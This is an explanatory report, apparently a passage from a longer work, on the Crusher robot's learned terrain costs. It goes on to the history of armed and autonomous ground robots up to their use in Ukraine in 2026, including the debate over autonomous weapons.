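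For a third map, the software learned costs for the classifier's five terrain types instead of using the full set of features, and the map's loss was 0.52. Choosing the five costs automatically therefore accounted for 0.04 of the improvement, and the other 0.09 came from keeping details that the classifier had discarded. Even the best of the three maps was far from reproducing the expert's routes.

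A team member who had not worked on the overhead cost maps drew the test routes on a site of about 60 km². The learned map scored 0.551 and the hand-made one 0.675, where lower is better. That is an improvement of 18%, although Silver and colleagues report 23%, apparently because they divided by the learned map's score instead of the hand-made map's. In normal use, LEARCH cut the work of preparing a test site from a day or two to an hour or two, not counting the raw image processing that both methods need.

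After small trials in 2006, LEARCH became the standard way to make Crusher's prior maps in 2007 and 2008. The vehicle had driven over 300 km with them by the time of Silver, Bagnell and Stentz's *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (2008). That distance proves that the maps were usable, but not that they were better than hand-made ones. For that, the team ran Crusher over the same course with each kind of map, at two sites several months apart:

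| Course and prior map | Distance | Average speed | Total onboard cost | Highest onboard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First course, learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| First course, hand-made | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| Second course, learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| Second course, hand-made | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| Second course, no map | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

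With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly farther but over easier ground, and its total onboard cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Having a map affected Crusher's speed more than which map it used. On the second course, however, the hand-made map led Crusher onto at least one patch of ground that scored far worse than any it crossed without a map.

The scores came from Crusher's onboard cost function, which the engineers had tuned by hand. It was a reasonable measure because the onboard sensors capture the ground in much finer detail than a satellite can, but it estimated how difficult the terrain was and did not count damage or interventions. Crusher also drove each course only once per map. Silver and colleagues treated each stretch between waypoints as a separate trial and found that the difference in cost was significant at the 5% level and the difference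 in speed only at the 10% level.

### Learned costs on the vehicle

To train the onboard cost function, Crusher's safety operators drove the vehicle by remote control between waypoints. Three operators drove over several months, in different places and weather, but the whole training set covered less than an hour and under 3 km of driving. Each moment of a drive supplied many patches of ground that the human crossed and many more that the human avoided, so a short drive produced millions of data points. Most of these overlapped heavily, so they held much less information than the same number of independent points would.

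The team recorded the raw sensor data as well as the routes. When engineers changed the perception software, they could run the old recordings through it and learn new terrain costs without anyone driving again.

Costs learned with the global planner were too low for the local planner that had to use them, so Crusher drove too aggressively. The global planner, Field D*, can plan almost any route, but the local planner has only a limited set of motions. Suppose open ground costs 1 per meter, and Field D* can get around a rock by adding 1 m to the route. Any cost above 1 for the rock is then enough to reproduce a human's detour. But if the local planner's best available swerve adds 5 m, it will drive over the rock unless the rock costs more than 5.

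Training with the local planner fixed this, but the planner often had no single motion that matched what the human had done, which added noise to the learned costs. In a final version, the software first replaced each stretch of human driving with the most similar motion that the local planner could make. It chose this motion using the costs it had already learned with the global planner, looking for one that crossed low-cost ground and made progress toward the goal.

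Silver and colleagues compared the three resulting cost functions with the hand-tuned one in 295 trials each, over more than 150 km in total. The last column of the table converts each function's rate into a whole number of emergency stops.

| Cost function | Average speed command | Average turning rate | Forward/reverse switches per meter | Emergency stops per trial | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
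| Hand-tuned | 3.24 m/s | 6.56°/s | 0.107 | 0.027 | 8 |
| Learned with global planner | 3.34 m/s | 4.96°/s | 0.081 | 0.054 | 16 |
| Learned with local planner | 3.28 m/s | 5.93°/s | 0.100 | 0.034 | 10 |
| Learned with local planner and replanning | 3.39 m/s | 5.08°/s | 0.082 | 0.030 | 9 |

The emergency stops matter most, but there were too few for a precise comparison. Silver and colleagues mark the increase from 8 to 16 as statistically significant, but if two equally safe cost functions had 24 stops between them, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time. The mismatch between the planners is a good reason to believe the increase was real, but the counts alone don't establish it.

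The final version's 9 stops are even harder to interpret, and Silver and colleagues' 2011 paper reports 10 for what appear to be the same runs. Nine stops are compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 3.3 times that of the hand-tuned function. The trials make a catastrophic loss of safety unlikely, but they can't rule out a doubling of the risk. To reliably detect a 25% difference, the team would have needed roughly 300 stops and well over 1,000 km of driving with each cost function.

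The evidence on driving style is firmer, because the vehicle measured it continuously. With the final version, Crusher turned 23% less sharply on average, switched between forward and reverse 23% less often, and drew less motor current. The 5% gain in speed is doubtful, because the 2010 paper marks it as significant while the 2011 paper gives a p-value of 0.15 for the same averages. The hand-tuned function had probably steered Crusher around many things it could safely have driven over.

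Learning from demonstrations clearly saved labor. Collecting them took a few hours, compared with hundreds of hours for hand tuning. That comparison leaves out the research needed to develop LEARCH, and the learned function also relied on features that engineers had spent years refining. But later changes were quick, because if Crusher drove badly in a new kind of terrain, an operator could add a few minutes of driving and let the software learn again.

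### Learned terrain costs in later research

Researchers still use the approach. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) teaches maximum margin planning, and newer systems often use neural networks in place of Crusher's linear functions and small trees. The networks don't always do much better than linear functions. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) trained several kinds of cost function on about an hour of driving, much as Crusher's team had. On a measure of distance from the human's path, the best network scored 1.79, a linear function 1.85 and a simple obstacle map 3.22.

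*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) draws on far more driving, combining overhead data with 1,130 km of GPS tracks. Its robot's routes came within 5.5% of the distance humans drove. Crusher drove too aggressively because it learned costs through one particular planner, which the newer method avoids. In *TravSUITE*, Triest and Shaban (2026) train one system to learn costs from driving without human labels and to fill gaps in its terrain map. They found that the combination planned better than either part alone.

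Other systems measure the ground's effect on the vehicle instead of a driver's preferences. *DGT-Map* (2026) learns how much each place disturbs a particular vehicle traveling in a particular direction. Direction matters because driving straight up a slope is different from driving across it, and Crusher's terrain costs did not account for the difference. But Crusher's operators had demonstrated how much rough ground to accept for a shorter route, which a robot cannot determine from a map of disturbance alone.

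Researchers have also returned to predicting actions directly, with much larger models than ALVINN. *FastRoverVLA* (2026) uses a model to turn images into driving actions, and adjusts those actions to the vehicle's measured motion while the model computes its next prediction.

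## Armed ground robots: what was expected and what happened, 2002 to 2026

Spinner and Crusher were research vehicles, but their funders expected armed robots to follow within about 15 years. In 2000, a few months before DARPA funded its first UGCV contractors, the U.S. Congress set the armed forces a goal in *Public Law 106–398*: one-third of operational ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015. Congress also reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for demonstrating unmanned combat aircraft and ground vehicles with the armed services.

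Congress's goal covered only the vehicles that the Army would buy through Future Combat Systems (FCS), not the thousands of tanks and troop carriers already in service. Remotely controlled vehicles counted, so the Army could have met the goal without any autonomy. Congress evidently doubted that the existing plan would meet the goal, because it ordered the Secretary of Defense to report on how the Army would switch to one that could.

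Supporters of the robots stated the goal more strongly. In Assembly's *Partnership Developing Remote Combat Vehicles*, Donald Smith, an economic development official at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, called it a mandate covering a third of "all military vehicles". He was welcoming a $26.4 million contract for NREC and United Defense to develop Gladiator, a robot scout. The Marine Corps could have bought up to 200 of them.

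Spinner was the closest thing the Army had to a large combat robot. When DARPA unveiled it in 2003, the agency compared its size to the Armed Reconnaissance Vehicle planned for FCS. It compared Retarius, the smaller finalist, to a planned "mule" that would support soldiers on foot. A company announcement reprinted by ScienceBlog (2003) called NREC's vehicle suitable for armed reconnaissance. Spinner's size and payload suited that role, but it still had no perception.

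In July 2002, a newspaper reported the earliest forecast, attributed to NREC, that an armed vehicle would be in service by 2008. The newspaper called the vehicle "Stinger", which is almost certainly a mistake for Spinner, because it described a six-wheeled vehicle and the same $5.5 million contract that Carnegie Mellon News' *Carnegie Mellon Gets $5.5 Million Award from DARPA* reports for Spinner. Six years would have been very little time to turn an unbuilt prototype into a weapon soldiers could rely on.

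John Bares, NREC's director, was more cautious when he unveiled Crusher in 2006. He told Carnegie Mellon Today that such vehicles would first work in convoys and support roles, and only later in tactical ones. He said robots should be working alongside troops in five to ten years, or between 2011 and 2016. He also said Crusher was not meant for production, although engineers could develop it further for military use.

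The need for autonomy also varied by job, and the robots most likely to carry guns were not the ones that needed it most. According to Scientific American's *A New Robot Rolls, and a New Prize Is Set*, remote control would be enough for some missions, such as reconnaissance and fire support, but the developers wanted autonomy for ambulances, supply vehicles and sentries.

### Crusher's machine gun

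In June 2006, Electronic Design reported that researchers planned to add weapons to Crusher for that summer's field experiments. By early 2008 the vehicle had a Mini-Typhoon, a remotely controlled gun mount made by the Israeli company Rafael. Howard describes its gun as a .50-caliber rifle. Caldwell, in the Associated Press report *Unmanned Ground Vehicle Tested At Fort Bliss*, calls it a .50-caliber machine gun, which is more likely on that kind of mount.

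At the February 2008 demonstration, a researcher controlled Crusher's gun and cameras with an iPod Touch. There is no known record of Crusher firing, though it may have done so on a closed range. DARPA never intended to send it into combat, and Caldwell wrote that it would "never see battle". Stephen Welby, who ran the DARPA office that funded Crusher, said the test trucks were not equipped for combat and left further development to the Army.

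The gun and the driving software did separate jobs. Crusher's software chose a path, while a human pointed the gun. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) divides robotic weapons into three categories according to the human's part in an attack:

- with a human *in* the loop, the robot attacks only on a human's command;
- with a human *on* the loop, it can select and attack targets while a human watches and can override it;
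- with a human *out of* the loop, it does both without any human involvement.

These categories don't depend on whether a human drives the robot. A robot could cross 20 km of desert unaided and still need a human to fire its gun, as Crusher apparently did. A fixed gun that picked its own targets would belong in the out-of-the-loop category even though it can't move.

The trials therefore provide no evidence about whether a robot could choose targets. NREC measured speed, distance, terrain and interventions. To judge a targeting system, testers would need to know how often it mistook a civilian for a soldier, including when people were hiding, surrendering or trying to deceive it. They would also have to set a much stricter standard, since eight mistaken attacks would be intolerable. Crusher's eight emergency stops in 39 km were tolerable because it usually lost only a few seconds when it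 misjudged a bush.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor at the University of Sheffield, became one of the best-known critics of autonomous weapons. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) used Crusher as an example of the move toward robots that would find and destroy targets without human intervention. He acknowledged that humans still made the final decision to fire the weapons on armed robots then in use. But he expected that to change, because the Army wanted one soldier to control many robots and nobody can steer several at once.

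His main objection was that robots could not tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. Cameras, heat sensors and ladar might show that something was a person, but little more. Programmers also had no usable definition of a civilian. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians essentially as people who are not combatants, and applying that definition takes common sense. An attacker may need to understand what people intend, for example when insurgents are burying their dead or someone has forced children to carry empty rifles.

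Sharkey raised two further problems, proportionality and responsibility. An attack that kills civilians can be lawful if the expected harm is not excessive compared with the military advantage, but there is no formula for comparing the two. Sharkey (2012) argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that software can help with the easy part, choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest people near a target, but that the hard part, deciding whether to attack at all, requires a human commander's judgment. Responsibility is a problem because nobody can punish a robot, and the blame for a wrongful killing could fall on the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the officials who approved the weapon.

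A longer range makes these problems worse. Sharkey compared autonomous robots to the BLU-108, an American munition that releases four warheads, which use heat and laser sensors to find vehicles. The warheads cannot tell a tank from a bus, but they can only hit things within about 820 feet (250 m), so a human can check the area first. A ground robot can go as far as its fuel allows, and DARPA had wanted Spinner to travel 450 km.

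Crusher, however, was a poor example of an autonomous weapon. In slides from a talk, Sharkey (2013) listed it with the words "fully autonomous capability". NREC was partly responsible for the confusion. In its 2006 brochure, *Crusher Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle*, NREC listed "full autonomy" as a control mode and promised missions without any human interaction, but it was describing missions to cross terrain. The published accounts of Crusher's software do not describe any means of identifying an enemy.

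Supporters of armed robots made two arguments in response. The simpler was that robots would keep soldiers out of danger, which NREC also gave as a reason for building Crusher. Sharkey accepted that they would reduce the physical risk to the side using them. But a remotely controlled gun protects its operator as well as an autonomous one does, as long as the radio link holds, so this is mostly an argument for unmanned vehicles and only partly for autonomous targeting.

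The roboticist Ronald Arkin went further, arguing that robots could follow the laws of war better than people do. Sharkey quotes his belief that they "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". One reason supporters give is that anger and frustration would not cloud a robot's decisions. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman added that insisting that there be someone to prosecute could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. Wing Commander Guy Edwards, writing in the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, found none of the objections compelling and warned that countries that chose to go without such weapons could be at a severe military disadvantage.

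Sharkey replied that Arkin had proposed software for applying rules, and that it relied on others to build systems that could tell soldiers from civilians. This is a strong reply because a robot that never gets angry can still kill a farmer if it classifies him as a soldier, and a rule against shooting civilians will not prevent that.

Some of Sharkey's technical claims have not held up. Software can now detect and follow moving people in real time. In 2009 he said that laboratory systems for recognizing faces and expressions could not do this. The lack of a written definition also matters less than he thought, because software can learn distinctions that nobody can write down. Crusher's terrain costs are an example, since NREC's drivers could demonstrate their preferences much better than they could explain them.

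But a robot can learn a distinction from examples only if its sensors capture what makes the difference. Crusher could not learn to avoid a ditch that plants had hidden completely. Whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a guard or a prisoner may depend on things no camera can see, and a better classifier would not solve that. Human soldiers face the same difficulty, so Arkin could still be right in some settings. Showing that would require comparing humans and machines in the same situations, which Crusher's trials did not attempt.

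The US Defense Department chose to regulate autonomous weapons instead of banning them. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must approve most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before fielding. A gun that a remote operator aims and fires, like Crusher's, does not need this approval.

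### The Army's large robots

Howard reports that the Army's vehicle research center gave NREC $14.4 million for Crusher's successor, the Autonomous Platform Demonstrator, an updated version with a newer frame, suspension and hybrid drive. NREC would also develop a control system linking the robot to its operators. Steve DiAntonio, NREC's business director, told AFCEA that UPI had never set out to show how Crusher would work with the mission planning in FCS. The new contract would let the Army examine that. A Network World article quoted in Slashdot's *Carnegie Mellon Gets $14.4M to Build Robo-Tank* predicted that unmanned ground vehicles would eventually carry anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles.

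FCS ended before any of this could lead to a combat vehicle. Boeing announced in March 2009 that all of the program's unmanned vehicles had passed an early design review (*Future Combat Systems Unmanned Vehicles Complete Preliminary Design Reviews*, 2009). The Defense Department canceled FCS a few months later. Some of the robots, including Lockheed Martin's MULE, a 2.5-ton six-wheeled vehicle, continued in a smaller program. The Army canceled the MULE's transport and mine-clearing versions in December 2009 and the armed version in July 2011. Soldiers would have fired the armed version's weapons by remote control.

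That also made Congress's goal moot. The target of making a third of combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 applied only to those bought through FCS, and FCS never delivered any.

Later Army experiments kept humans in control of both driving and shooting. The U.S. Army's *Ripsaw could lead Soldiers into battle someday* describes a test in which a small tracked vehicle called Ripsaw drove ahead of a crewed armored carrier. A soldier in the carrier, up to a kilometer behind, controlled the Ripsaw and its gun by radio. The Army already used the same type of gun mount on crewed vehicles and had fielded more than 10,000 of them. Remote control was much less ambitious than Crusher's navigation, but soldiers already knew how to use the weapon. The Army next planned a family of armed robots called the Robotic Combat Vehicle, but dropped the program in 2025 without fielding any.

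Research on driving made more progress. DARPA started RACER, short for Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency, in 2021 to develop navigation software that could work on many vehicles. In the March 2023 trials, teams including Carnegie Mellon drove a fleet of 12 vehicles for 246 miles in 24.6 hours, according to Army Technology. Their average of 10 mph compares with Crusher's median of 7 mph at Fort Bliss, although the courses and vehicles were different. Individual runs were only 4 to 11 miles long, and a safety operator followed in another vehicle. DARPA wanted few interventions, but Army Technology does not report how many there were, so the trials cannot be compared with NREC's claim of 12 km between interventions.

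RACER's clearest advance over Crusher is that it needs less preparation. Crusher followed GPS waypoints and drove faster with a map made from overhead data. According to DARPA's own descriptions in Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA's RACER Program Crosses Finish Line*, RACER vehicles can drive without GPS or routes mapped in advance, and engineers can adapt the software to a new environment in about a day, where earlier systems often took weeks.

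Soldiers tried the software in two experiments late in the program. In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood used a large tracked RACER robot with a mine-clearing charge, a line of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield. A month later, RACER buggies scouted for the opposing force in a training battle at Fort Irwin in California. Stuart Young, who ran the program, said a robot could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 to 15 km into enemy territory. Neither task required the robot to decide whom to attack. DARPA then wound down the program and offered the software to the armed services and private companies, but that does not guarantee the Army will buy robots to run it.

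### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's army, not America's, put ground robots into combat in large numbers. Its robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation and combat missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. In November, a battalion commander said robots handled about 80% of front-line logistics for Ukraine's Third Army Corps, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). That figure covers one corps and comes from one of its officers, so it may not be typical.

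Bares correctly predicted that robots would do support work before taking on tactical roles, but his dates were too early for work of this kind and scale. On a looser reading, his forecast had nearly come true when he made it. By 2009, Sharkey counted 4,000 to 6,000 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, mostly small machines for bomb disposal and surveillance.

The armed robots have had mixed results. In early November 2026, Axe (2026) reported in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Russian drones had defeated a robot assault. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the account to Russian sources and lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among the robots' payloads. The details are uncertain because the Russians had a reason to publicize a Ukrainian failure.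 "Zero soldiers" means only that no soldiers advanced with the machines, since operators were probably steering the robots and firing their weapons from farther back.

Reported losses of Russian ground robots are high, but the counts disagree. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that claim alongside the Ukrainian General Staff's separate total of 3,213 losses since 2022. The two figures cannot be counting the same thing, because the one for eleven months is larger than the one for nearly five years. The larger figure may include robots that were only damaged, or several hits on the same robot. Both figures come from Ukraine, a party to the war, and neither covers Ukraine's own losses.

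Most of the driving still appears to be teleoperation. The best evidence is that self-driving missions were still news at the end of 2026. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a robot that covered almost 20 km with nobody steering. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* reports a combat mission of the same length. A few days later, Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reported another claim to a world first, from the manufacturer Tencore. In an interview published on November 11, Tencore had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the first. Nobody would announce such missions as world firsts if thousands of robots were already driving themselves every month.

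Crusher crossed 42 km of desert in 2008, more than twice the distance of the mission that Mukhina describes. It was not under attack, but it had to find its own way across unfamiliar ground, while the Ukrainian robot followed a route that troops had already scanned in 3D. Following a scanned route is easier and suits supply runs, which repeat the same routes. It is less useful when shelling has changed the ground or a unit has to leave the route.

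The crew also remained, and with the software driving, they could watch for mines and Russian drones. Soldiers at Fort Bliss had preferred a similar arrangement, watching the sensor images while Crusher drove. This also supports Sharkey's point that remote driving ties up soldiers and creates pressure for more autonomy, though here the pressure has led to autonomous driving, not necessarily autonomous targeting.

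The vehicles themselves differ most from what NREC expected. DiAntonio thought the military's next big step would be larger and faster robots. Crusher was nearly 17 ft long and 8.5 ft wide, and weighed 13,200 lb empty. Ukraine's common supply robots typically weigh well under a ton and can't climb a 4 ft step as Crusher could, but they cost about as much as a car, so an army can afford to lose them.

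Caldwell exaggerates the gap by calling Crusher a $30 million machine. That is roughly the cost of the whole program, including two vehicles, their software and years of trials, and a production model would have been far cheaper. But even at $1.75 million each, a tenth of each Crusher's share of the $35 million program, ten thousand would have cost $17.5 billion. Axe reports that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Crusher's strong hull would have offered limited protection against drones, since NREC designed it to survive rocks and tree stumps.

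Ukraine has also used at least one unmanned vehicle that was probably heavier than Crusher. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* that troops fitted an old armored personnel carrier with explosives and remote controls, then drove it into Russian lines.
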